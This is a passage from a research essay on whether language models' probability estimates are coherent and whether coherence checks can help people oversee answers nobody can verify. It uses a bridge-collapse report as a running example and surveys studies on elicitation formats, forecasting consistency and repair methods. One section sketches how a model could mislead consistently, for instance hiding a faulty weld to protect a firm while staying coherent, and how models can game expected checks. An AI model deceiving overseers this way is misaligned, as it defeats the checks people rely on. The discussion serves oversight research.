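Andrews and Sarkar also put several of the 14 questions into one request. The profit fell when each request paired an event with its complement, such as "any gain" and its opposite, but rose when each request paired two loosely related events, neither of which entailed the other. When a single request contained all 14 questions, the profit dropped almost to zero, to about the amount that rounding would produce.

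The full list makes coherence easy. A model that gives 15%, 35%, 35% and 15% for the four ranges can work out the other ten answers by addition. With a pair of complements, it can work out one answer from the other, but a loosely related pair doesn't allow even that. The second question in a loose pair may shift the answer to the first, as an irrelevant note might, without giving the model anything to check that answer against. Claims on the same page of an accident report are often more like a loose pair than a full list.

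These conditions used only GPT-OSS-120B, which was already the most coherent of the 15 models. Nobody knows whether the full list would have reduced incoherence as much in Mistral Small 3.2, which started out far less coherent.

A model that sees several questions together can still give incoherent answers. *JevBench* (2026) tested 21 decision models, which return probabilities for the questions in a request. Nineteen answer every question independently. One of the other two, OpenThai-SystemOne, sees the earlier questions when it answers the later ones. Reversing the order of the questions left its answers unchanged in only 13% of tests. When a request contained the same question twice, the two answers agreed in only 67% of tests.

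### Numbers that add up by arithmetic

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that we can't tell from confidences given together whether a model's judgments are coherent, because the model can make them add up "via simple arithmetic". Suppose there are only four possible causes, and in separate sessions a model gives 60% to a bad weld, 50% to poor steel, 40% to a ship collision and 50% to a washed-out foundation, for a total of 200%. In a single list, the same model might write 30%, 25%, 20% and 25%, or 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Both lists are coherent, but in the second the model may have kept its first figure and divided the remaining 40% among the other causes.

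They consider the excess in separate sessions useful because it shows how little information the model has. A model with no information about someone's birth year may give 60% to 1980 when a question mentions 1980, and 60% to 1990 when another mentions 1990. They call this suggestibility. They accept that it may not be irrational, since each question contains a different hint. The same defense might apply to the physicians whose separate estimates added up to 164%. In a test, Qwen3-8B separately rated up to ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its total confidence was higher on average for the questions it had answered wrongly.

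Their method, DINCo, uses this excess to correct the original confidence. The model first answers a question and generates several rival answers. It then rates each answer in a separate request. A small language model compares the answers, so that two rivals with the same meaning count half each and a rival that doesn't contradict the original answer counts for little. The corrected confidence is

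c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ uᵢkᵢcᵢ),

where c₀ is the confidence in the original answer, cᵢ the confidence in rival i, uᵢ its weight for being distinct from the other rivals, and kᵢ its weight for contradicting the original answer. In the bridge example, the weld's 60% becomes 60/200, or 30%. DINCo finally averages this figure with the share of repeated answers that agree with the original. The division assumes that the questions inflate confidence in all the rivals by the same factor. If mentioning a weld is more persuasive than mentioning a foundation, some distortion will remain.

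One part of the study comes close to directly comparing joint and separate elicitation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, listed several answers to each hard factual question, with a confidence for each answer. The researchers then kept the answers, discarded the confidences and asked for new ones separately.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, GPT-4.1 | Calibration error, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
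|---|---|---|
| Given together in one list | 33.8 points | 53.5 points |
| Given separately, then divided by the total | 21.3 points | 20.8 points |
| The same, averaged with agreement | 16.1 points | 7.9 points |

The separate confidences were much better calibrated but hardly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one fell from 63% to 61% for GPT-4.1 and rose from 57% to 60% for Gemini. Much of the gain in calibration may therefore come from lower confidence overall on questions the models often got wrong.

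Wang and Stengel-Eskin also applied DINCo to biographies of 183 people. They split each biography into claims, generated rivals for every claim and compared the results with Wikipedia. For Qwen3-8B, calibration error was 43.3 points when the model judged its own claims, 16.2 with agreement among repeated biographies, and 7.6 with DINCo. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the figures were 52.7, 19.7 and 17.2, but the division alone gave the lowest error, 12.3.

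These results show that asking separate questions can improve the confidences in a long text, but DINCo compares each claim only with rivals generated for that claim, not with the other claims in the biography. Applied to the bridge report, it might lower the weld's 35% without detecting that the confidences in the weld and the steel add up to more than the confidence in the material defect. The biography test also never had the model rate all the claims together.

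### Coherence at the expense of the evidence

Answering several questions in one response can also make the answers less faithful to the evidence. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave six models two points on an unknown curve, told them what family of curves it belonged to, and asked for its height at other places, either one at a time or all in one response. The heights in a single response formed more coherent curves but fitted the stated family less well, because early errors carried forward. The curves could also differ from one run to the next even when the model was confident at each step.

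A report can go wrong in the same way as the height predictions, although judging claims is a different task. Suppose the model's summary puts the probability of a material defect at 50%, and the next page puts a bad weld at 35%. To stay coherent, the model can then give poor steel at most 15%, even if the laboratory findings support 30%. Another run that starts with 65% for a material defect could give poor steel the full 30%. Both reports would pass a coherence check, so a reader would have to compare several runs to find the problem.

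Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared joint and separate answers in more recent models. In one experiment, models read 20 character sketches, including one of Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird species he sees. They judged a claim that fitted the sketch (Tomasz belongs to a birdwatching club), one that didn't (Tomasz drives a long-haul truck), the claim that both were true, and the claim that at least one was true. The models received the four claims either in separate sessions or in one request.

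Jhang subtracted the confidence in the less fitting claim from the confidence in both claims together. Under the laws of probability, this difference can't be positive. On average, it was higher in separate sessions than in a shared response, by 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 3.4 and 3.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. All four effects are smaller than five points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. For Sonnet, and for Flash at high effort, the average difference was already negative in separate sessions. The shift therefore doesn't show that a shared response reduced the number of violations.

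A second experiment tested four other models on scenarios with three possibilities, exactly one of which was true. Jhang knew the correct probabilities, so the experiment could measure the accuracy of the models' confidences as well as their totals.

| How the models gave the three probabilities | Average total | Average error | Average error after rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one response, with an instruction to make them add up to 100% | 102.58% | 9.05 points | 8.67 points |
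| In one response, without that instruction | 101.11% | 7.63 points | 7.40 points |
| In separate sessions | 100.30% | 8.44 points | 6.96 points |

The instruction to reach 100% made the answers less accurate. The average total was closest to 100% in separate sessions, but totals that are too high and too low, such as 110% and 90%, cancel out in an average. Rescaling reduced the error by about 1.5 points for the separate answers and 0.2 for the unconstrained joint answers. This suggests that individual totals missed 100% by more in separate sessions. After rescaling, the difference in error between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. Separate questions may have helped more in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's study because their models had to recall facts, and a model that can't recall a fact is more open to suggestion.

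Jhang mainly asked whether a model estimates a probability more accurately when it gives several estimates in one response. On problems that required updating a probability after new evidence, a single direct estimate was off by 5.1 points on average. The error was 7.8 points when the model gave several estimates and 10.5 when it also gave each one a weight. A short written calculation cut the error to 0.8. Ignoring the weights in a response that contained them changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the extra error came from asking for weights rather than from using them.

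The effect of the format also depended on the model. In another test, models were told that an outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one raised GPT-OSS-120B's error by 10.7 points but lowered Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect coherence on the full list of 14 events may therefore not carry over to other models.

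### From a list to a report

When the claims come in a list, the model sees from the start which ones it has to rate, and they sit side by side. In a report, the model may give a material defect 50% in the summary before it has decided to discuss poor steel. The 35% and the 30% may follow pages later in different sections, and the text never gives their total. Many of the claims have a word such as "likely" instead of a number, so they can't be added up. The model also writes from beginning to end, so it can't go back and change the summary unless it drafts the report in its reasoning first.

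Models do contradict plain facts over much shorter distances. *Lost in Stories* (2026) quotes a story by a language model whose second paragraph describes a box labelled "Donations - 1983". Twelve paragraphs later, a character remembers that the donation took place in middle school, in the late 1970s. A reader can find that contradiction by comparing two sentences, but has to combine three to find the main fault in the bridge report.

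Some tests of AI research reports look for conflicts between levels of confidence, but only in a simple form. The grading instructions in *TVIR* (2026) give the example of a report whose results point to "unlikely to succeed" but whose conclusion claims "almost certain to succeed". A grader who follows them would catch such a reversal, but would count every contradiction as one issue, whatever its size. The rule for such reversals also does not require the grader to add up the confidences in rival causes.

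Other studies compare the confidence attached to each claim in a text with whether the claim is true. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), a DeepSeek model wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each. Its confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for claims that Wikipedia contradicted, though there were only five contradicted claims. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer, which improved their calibration. Neither study tested whether the confidences within an answer were consistent with one another.

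Research on hedging has a similar gap. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), earlier evaluations generally examined hedging, stated confidence and refusals to answer one at a time. No published study appears to have calculated an arbitrage profit for the confidences in a long prose answer, or compared it with the profit for the same claims in a list.

### An experiment with three formats

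Researchers could make this comparison with existing methods. They could invent 100 bridge collapses, so that no model could answer from memory, and write a file on each with inspection logs, laboratory findings and witness statements. Every file would list the possible causes, so that no question would give the model more information than another, as some questions did in the census study. Half the files would include enough statistics to determine the correct probabilities. In the other half, as with the original bridge, nobody could know the cause.

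The researchers would choose about a dozen claims for each file in advance, including a full partition of the causes, a packed description such as "a material defect", its negation, and a conjunction and both its parts. Because they would know how the claims are related, a labeller's mistakes could not create false violations. The model would then rate the same claims under several conditions.

| Condition | What the model does | What it helps to measure |
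|---|---|---|
| Report with numbers | Writes several pages, with a percentage for each claim and related claims in different sections | Coherence in long prose |
| Report with words | Writes the same kind of report using only hedges | The effect of verbal confidence |
| Table | Rates all the claims in random order, with no row for totals | The effect of seeing the claims side by side |
| Separate sessions | Rates one claim per session after reading the file | Coherence without sight of the other answers |
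| Separate sessions with the report | Rates one claim per session after reading its own report with the confidences removed | The effect of the report's argument without its numbers |

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated sentences from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" got ratings from 45 to 65, and one sentence with no hedge got 70 to 85. The researchers would therefore have to turn every sentence in the report with words into a range, including the unhedged ones. For a fair comparison, they should widen the percentages in the other report by the same amount, since ranges can hide violations.

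The researchers would also need to know how much incoherence comes from random variation. When Meyer and colleagues held a model's answers fixed and asked for its confidence in different but equivalent ways, the confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Repeating every condition and using several wordings for each question would show how much profit such shifts in confidence produce by themselves.

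Two additions would test whether the confidences in a joint answer are coherent only because the model made them add up. One is to vary which cause comes last in the table. If the model gives the last cause whatever is left over, a cause's confidence will change with its position. The other is to leave a claim out of the table, such as "the cause was either a bad weld or poor steel", and ask about it in a fresh session. If the table gives the two causes 35% and 30%, the fresh answer should be about 65%. An answer of 50% would suggest that the numbers in the table add up but don't reflect a stable view of the evidence.

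Current models can also reason before they write, and some may draft something like a table before they start the report. Running each condition at low and high reasoning effort would help show whether such drafting matters. If the difference in profit between two conditions varied from file to file with a standard deviation of, say, 0.03, the average difference over 100 files would have a standard error of 0.003, small enough to detect a gap of one percentage point.

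If the reports are about as coherent as the tables, tests in separate sessions overstate the incoherence readers see. If the reports are no more coherent than the separate answers, those tests are a reasonable substitute for checking reports directly. The reports could even be less coherent than the separate answers, as Andrews and Sarkar's results with loose pairs and stray remarks suggest. The files with known probabilities would show whether any gain in coherence lowers accuracy, as it did when Lei and Cooper's models drew a whole curve at once.

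## Coherence checks as a way to oversee claims that cannot be verified

The council that ordered the bridge report can't check the report's conclusions against the truth. This is an example of what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on questions where people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, either because the system knows more than they do or because nobody has the answer. A coherence check is attractive because it compares a model's answers only with one another.

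The argument for coherence checks starts from the fact that incoherent confidences can't all be right, as long as the claims keep the same meaning and the model has the same evidence for each.

The argument also assumes that an overseer can find the violation without knowing which claims are true. To find the bridge report's main fault, an engineer needs to know that a bad weld is a material defect, which is much easier to establish than whether the weld was bad. If both premises hold, a check can prove a fault in an answer that nobody can verify.

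A failed check proves that some number is wrong, but the council also wants to know how far to trust the report. The check can help with this only if unreliable reports fail it more often than reliable ones, and logic alone can't show that they do. If careful and careless reports failed equally often, a failure would still reveal a mistake, but it would be no reason to distrust the report's other conclusions.

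### Chess, forecasts and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed the argument as it applies to systems that outperform people. Their main example was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine stronger than any human. People can't tell whether its rating of a difficult position is right, but the rules of chess guarantee that certain positions are equally good. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it doesn't change how good the position is.

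The engine rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move the engine recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
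| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but some exposed blunders. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

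Such failures become harder to find as systems improve. When the engine searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used a program that bred boards to make the ratings differ. This raised the share of differences above 0.5 from 0.05% on random boards to between 0.2% and 0.5%. An overseer who tests randomly chosen groups of claims could likewise miss faults that a deliberate search would find.

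Fluri and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on forecasts. GPT-4's confidences in an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 10.9% of 175 pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 also had "strong" violations in 58.8% of 51 tests of Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). That figure looks worse than it is because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over four points counted as a strong violation.

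Coherence checks also work for decisions. A bail decision is often impossible to verify, because a suspect who stays in jail has no chance to reoffend outside, but a longer criminal record should never help a suspect get bail. Researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with each suspect's criminal record made clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one.

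### Whether incoherent forecasters are less accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether incoherent forecasts also tend to be inaccurate in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, all since superseded. The questions were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, so they could compare the forecasts with what happened. They turned the questions into logically related groups for ten kinds of check, and the models answered each question separately.

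Their measure of incoherence also imagines a bettor, but it is stricter near 0% and 100% than the arbitrage profit used so far. If a model gives a claim confidence a and its negation confidence b, the violation is

−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

Confidences of 50% in a claim and 60% in its negation give a violation of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failure. Confidences of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but their violation is about 0.057. The bridge report's confidences of 50% that there is a material defect and 45% that there is none give a violation of only 0.0025, so that pair would pass.

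The next table shows the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Bounds on a conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complements | 0.60 | −0.36 |
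| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Checks on conditional probabilities did best, while the simplest check, on complements, had a correlation in the wrong direction for one set of questions. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the ten checks combined were only slightly more informative than an ordinary exam. The other measure, which compares violations with the random variation expected from sampling, had higher correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66. But there were few forecasters, and the more capable models may have been better at both forecasting and giving coherent answers.

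Further results suggest that incoherence is more a symptom of poor forecasting than a cause of it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts. The model's violations on the same ten checks fell by 15% overall, although its consistency on complements got worse.

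All these correlations compare one forecaster with another. An overseer with a single model needs to know whether that model's incoherent answers are worse than its coherent ones. In *Latent Coherence*, the incoherent answers were worse for all seven models, although arithmetic alone accounts for some of that link.

### Evidence from people

Research on human judgment gives a better idea of why coherence might indicate accuracy. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) adjusted each person's probabilities to make them coherent and gave more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. The resulting group forecasts were up to 30% better than a simple average.

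In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed these data to separate the effect of the weights from that of the adjustment. Fifty-eight students had judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students judged one statement from each topic before returning to any topic, while the other 28 judged the four statements on each topic together.

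After adjusting everyone's answers, Collins and colleagues found that the weights reduced the average error by up to 21%. The weights helped more when related statements were far apart. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to "one of the two" without thinking about probability, but someone who is guessing has to remember an answer from about sixty questions earlier to stay coherent. When the statements appear together, a guesser can make the numbers fit, so coherence no longer distinguishes the people who know from those who are guessing.

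This is a good reason to question a model in fresh sessions. The parallel isn't perfect, though, because a model with a fixed false belief will give the same wrong answer in every session.

Coherence on one topic was a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Collins and colleagues found little improvement when they based the weights for each topic on students' answers about the other 59 topics, and almost none for students who had judged related statements together. Weights from a different question worked better in a task about turtle genetics, where coherence and accuracy required the same skill because participants could calculate the right answers with Bayes' theorem.

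Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, measured the skill directly with a questionnaire on the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, people with higher scores were more accurate, and the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic they measured. An earlier poster by Ho and Budescu (2020) reports a correlation of −0.41 between questionnaire scores and forecasting errors among 243 users of a public forecasting site, which is substantial but accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

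These findings may not carry over to language models. A person who applies the rules of probability correctly has probably also learned to weigh evidence carefully. But current models already score almost perfectly on probability problems that supply all the numbers, so such a questionnaire would hardly distinguish between them, and a high score might be little evidence of what they know about bridges.

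### Coherent answers that are wrong

The most obvious objection to coherence checks is that a coherent answer can be completely false. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes checks that cover everything the laws of probability imply for a given set of answers. If a model passes, no further test of those answers can show that they are incoherent. But Andrews stresses that the probabilities behind the answers could still be arbitrary.

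Philosophers have long debated a similar problem. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, but they usually use "coherence" to mean that beliefs support one another, which is more than obeying the laws of probability. In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a more coherent set of beliefs, in this sense, can be less probable. Suppose the bridge report includes the claims that inspectors found the welds sound in spring and that a weld failed in July. These two claims fit together awkwardly. Adding the claim that an overloaded lorry damaged the weld in June makes the story more coherent, because it explains how both could be true. But if the first two claims have a joint probability of 30%, and the lorry claim has a probability of 40% given those two, all three together have a probability of only 12%.

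Defenders of coherentism can reply that the individual beliefs may become more probable even though the whole set becomes less so. Agreement is evidence when it comes from independent sources. Suppose two witnesses, each right 70% of the time, have to say which of two equally likely causes brought the bridge down. If they judge independently and agree, the probability that they are right is about 84%. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 70%. The claims in one report all come from the same model, so their agreement is more like repetition than independent testimony.

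A model can also pass coherence checks by being certain of everything. Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence in the typical answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, but nearly all its confidences were close to 0% or 100%. On a scale where a confidence of 50% scores 0, 90% scores 0.53 and complete certainty scores 1, the model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question.

Answering 50% to everything also passes some checks, because it satisfies the laws for complements and total probability and gives every paraphrase the same number. Collins and colleagues found four people in the turtle task who had done this. The four people's answers were perfectly coherent but off by about 25 points on average, and the weighting method sometimes gave them enough weight to determine the group's answer.

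An overseer can guard against both patterns. If a model answers 50% to everything, asking about three claims of which exactly one must be true will reveal it, because the answers add up to 150%. Karvetski and colleagues weighted people's forecasts by coherence, and found that accuracy improved when the weights ignored whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to 100%, since people who answer 50% out of ignorance always pass that check. To detect certainty that doesn't reflect knowledge, the overseer can ask about things the model can't know. SmolLM3-3B, another model in Dragonevskiy's study, was much less certain about invented things than about real ones, which suggests that its confidence reflected some knowledge.

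### Models that adapt to the check

A model that sees related questions together can make its numbers add up. It can also pass a check it expects without becoming more coherent in general. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both. Its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The usual remedy is to make the checks hard to predict by using fresh sessions and testing randomly chosen laws. Training a model on the check itself creates a stronger version of the same problem.

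A model that misleads people consistently is harder to catch than one that contradicts itself. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This is plausible for a person who has to remember a story, but it can fail for a model that applies the same false assumption everywhere.

Suppose the model's real credences are those of the repaired bridge report: 35% for a bad weld, 30% for poor steel and 35% for no material defect. To protect the welding firm, it answers every question as if the weld were certainly sound. It gives 0% to a bad weld, 46% to poor steel and 54% to no defect. These numbers are coherent because removing one possibility from a probability distribution and rescaling the rest produces another distribution. The model can do this without access to its earlier answers, so asking each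 question in a fresh session won't expose the deception.

The overseer's best response is to add claims that people can verify to the coherence check. If the laboratory found cracks typical of a failing weld, a model hiding the weld's failure must deny the finding, deny that such cracks point to the weld, or give incoherent answers. People can then investigate the denial. This works only where the hidden claim has consequences that someone can check.

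### Searching for knowledge inside a model

Instead of relying on what a model writes, researchers have tried to use consistency to find what it knows. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes on models' internal activity without giving them any right answers. Each question became a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. If the probe gave these statements the values p and q, training minimized

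(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first term pushes the two values to add up to 1, and the second rules out answering 50% to everything. On average, the resulting probes were somewhat more accurate than the models' own answers to the same questions.

In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy these conditions, not just knowledge. Suppose a probe detects only whether a bridge crossed a river, not why it collapsed. For bridges over rivers, it gives 1 to the "yes" statement and 0 to the "no" statement, and for other bridges it does the reverse. Both terms of the formula are then exactly zero. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, and probes learned to detect which word had been added.

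Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this problem by treating coherence as only one of four signs of belief. Another is accuracy on questions with known answers, and a river detector would fail that test. But the test requires known answers, and consistency checks were supposed to work without them. Researchers have to assume that a probe which works on questions with known answers also works on questions nobody can verify.

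### Relations the overseer cannot judge

The argument for coherence checks depends on people being able to tell how claims are related even when they can't tell which are true. In technical subjects, people often can't tell how the claims are related either. For instance, deciding whether a pattern of cracks rules out a sudden overload may be as hard as deciding what caused the collapse. If the overseer asks the model how the claims are related, a mistaken or misleading model can distort the check as well as the answer.

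Paleka and colleagues had a language model verify that their questions were related as intended. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and admit that some may still have described different events. Building the relation into the question is safer, for example by adding "not" or joining two claims with "and". But such checks can't test whether the model understands the relations specific to bridges, where an expert report is most likely to go wrong.

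Another difficulty arises when a forecast affects what people do. Suppose the model gives the sister bridge a 30% chance of collapsing within five years, and the council would respond by closing the bridge, which would change the risk. Two forecasts made in separate sessions may differ because they are based on different responses from the council. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle such cases.

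### What a failed check is worth

How much an overseer learns from a check depends on how often good and bad answers fail it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are bad, and the check flags half the bad answers and a tenth of the good ones. It then flags 100 bad answers and 80 good ones, so a flag raises the chance that an answer is bad from 20% to 56%. Of the 820 answers that pass, 100 are bad, so a pass lowers that chance only to 12%.

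The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Bad share of flagged answers | Bad share of passing answers |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 56% | 12% |
| Only 2% of answers are bad | 9% | 1% |
| Mislabelled relations double the false alarms | 38% | 14% |
| The model makes its bad answers fit together, so the check flags only 5% of them | 11% | 21% |

In the last case, the flagged answers are better than the ones that pass. A check that works well on honest mistakes can therefore mislead an overseer if the model's bad answers are polished.

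Adding checks helps only if they catch different mistakes. If a second check had the same error rates as the first but its errors were independent, 7% of the answers that passed both would be bad. But suppose the 100 bad answers that passed the first check are coherent falsehoods, which pass every check. The second check would remove 72 more good answers and no bad ones, so the share of bad answers among those remaining would rise from 12% to 13%.

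The council could estimate such rates by running the check on reports about past collapses with known causes. The estimates might be too favourable, because the model may have read about those collapses and may make different kinds of mistakes about an unexplained one.

### Deciding what to examine

The evidence best supports using coherence checks to decide which answers people should examine first. In the original example, a reviewer with time for 180 answers would find 100 bad ones by reading those the check flagged, but only about 36 by choosing at random. The reviewer should still read some of the answers that passed, since half the bad ones are among them.

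Checks can also help an overseer choose what to ask next. The bets that earn a sure profit from the bridge report involve the weld, the steel and the material defect, so the engineer can ask the model what evidence it used for each. Checks can also identify subjects on which a model is less coherent. Qwen2.5-7B had a low median arbitrage profit overall and was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's relative ages. But when Dragonevskiy asked which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer, the medians were 0.43 and 0.48. For a statement and its negation, a profit of 0.43 means that the sum of the two confidences missed 100% by 86 points.

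Comparing models is also reasonable, because coherence was linked to accuracy among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, but all the models must answer the same questions in fresh sessions. The comparison should also report how extreme each model's confidences are, so that readers don't mistake unfounded certainty for good judgment. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 groups of related questions about events up to 2028. Anyone can use them to compare forecasters now, and the outcomes will show whether the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

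## Repairing and training for coherence

Someone who finds incoherent confidences in a report can correct the numbers or train the model to give better ones. Correcting them takes little computation and always lowers the total Brier penalty, but it can lower the confidence in a true claim. Training changes the model so that its new answers need less correction, but in one experiment half the models trained for coherence gave confidences that no longer tracked the truth.

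### The nearest coherent numbers

The usual repair replaces the confidences with the closest coherent set. For the bridge report, the closest set under squared distance is 55% for a material defect, 30% for the weld, 25% for the steel and 45% for no material defect, the same set that capped the bettor's profit. Hess and Levine prove that squared distance and many other measures each give only one closest set, so everyone who uses the same measure gets the same repair.

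Whatever caused the bridge to collapse, the total Brier penalty is lower for the repaired numbers than for the originals, but the penalty on an individual claim may not be. The table shows how each claim's penalty changes if the cause was a bad weld.

| Claim | Original | Repaired | Change in Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad weld (true) | 35% | 30% | +0.0675 |
| A material defect (true) | 50% | 55% | −0.0475 |
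| Poor steel (false) | 30% | 25% | −0.0275 |
| No material defect (false) | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.0075 |

The repair lowers the confidence in the right answer, so the original report would have been more useful to a reader who only wanted to know about the weld.

The repaired numbers also assign 0% to any other material defect, although the model's answers didn't exclude one. This happens because the closest coherent set always lies on the edge of the coherent region, and on this edge the probability of an unmentioned defect is zero. The engineer can avoid this by asking the model for the probability of another material defect before repairing the numbers. If the model answers 12%, the closest coherent set is 56% for a material defect, 28% for the weld, 23% for the steel, 5% for another material defect and 44% for no defect.

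The choice of distance matters most for small probabilities. Suppose three rival causes cover every possibility, and a model gives them confidences of 80%, 30% and 5%. Minimizing squared distance subtracts five percentage points from each, so the third cause drops to zero. Minimizing the distance that matches the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, multiplies all three odds by the same factor and leaves the third cause at about 3.5%. This second method fails if the model is certain of two rival causes at once, because every coherent set of probabilities is then infinitely far away. An engineer would first have to lower the certainties by hand, which could often be necessary with models that readily answer 100%.

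Dragonevskiy tried a repair of this kind on a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The repair raised the share of right answers from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for the same statement asked in two ways.

The repair can reduce the number of right answers even when the guarantee holds. Suppose a model gives a true statement 55% confidence in one wording and 35% in another. The repair changes both to 45%, which lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.625 to 0.605. But if an answer counts as right only when the true statement gets more than 50%, the model had one right answer before the repair and has none after it.

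### Merging conflicting estimates

The same method can combine several estimates of one claim, such as answers from different models or repeated answers from one model. If two answers give the weld 99% and 40%, an ordinary average gives 69.5%. Using the distance that matches the logarithmic score means averaging the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives 89% because extreme estimates get more weight. That extra weight is sensible if the 99% comes from someone who has seen the fracture, but it is dangerous when a model reports near-certainty for every claim.

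Hess and Levine show that averaging is the best method when each source reports a frequency from its own independent cases. The most likely true value is then the average weighted by the number of cases. If one engineer found bad welds in 3 of 10 collapses and another found them in 36 of 90, their combined estimate should be 39%. Repeated answers from one model don't meet this condition because they all draw on the same training and the same file, so a hundred of them may be little more informative than one.

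Repetition within a report causes a similar problem. If the bridge report states its 50% for a material defect in the summary, the main text and the conclusion, a repair that counts all three gives the defect about 53% instead of 55%. When each source is coherent, Hess and Levine compare only what the sources' statements imply and weight every source equally. Repeating a number, or adding that the opposite has the remaining probability, then doesn't increase a source's influence. For a single incoherent report, removing the repetitions first is a simpler precaution.

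### Recovering probabilities from inside the model

Researchers can look for more coherent probabilities in a model's internal activity instead of adjusting what it writes. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried this in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, using Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The questions were about dice, such as how likely eight rolls of a ten-sided die are to add up to more than 15.

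They trained a second network to compress the model's internal numbers for each question into ten numbers and then rebuild the originals. They also required the network to rebuild the internal numbers for the opposite question when the sign of the first number was reversed and the other nine were unchanged. An event and its opposite have log-odds of equal size and opposite sign, so the first number can serve as the log-odds of the event. The training did not use the correct answers to the questions.

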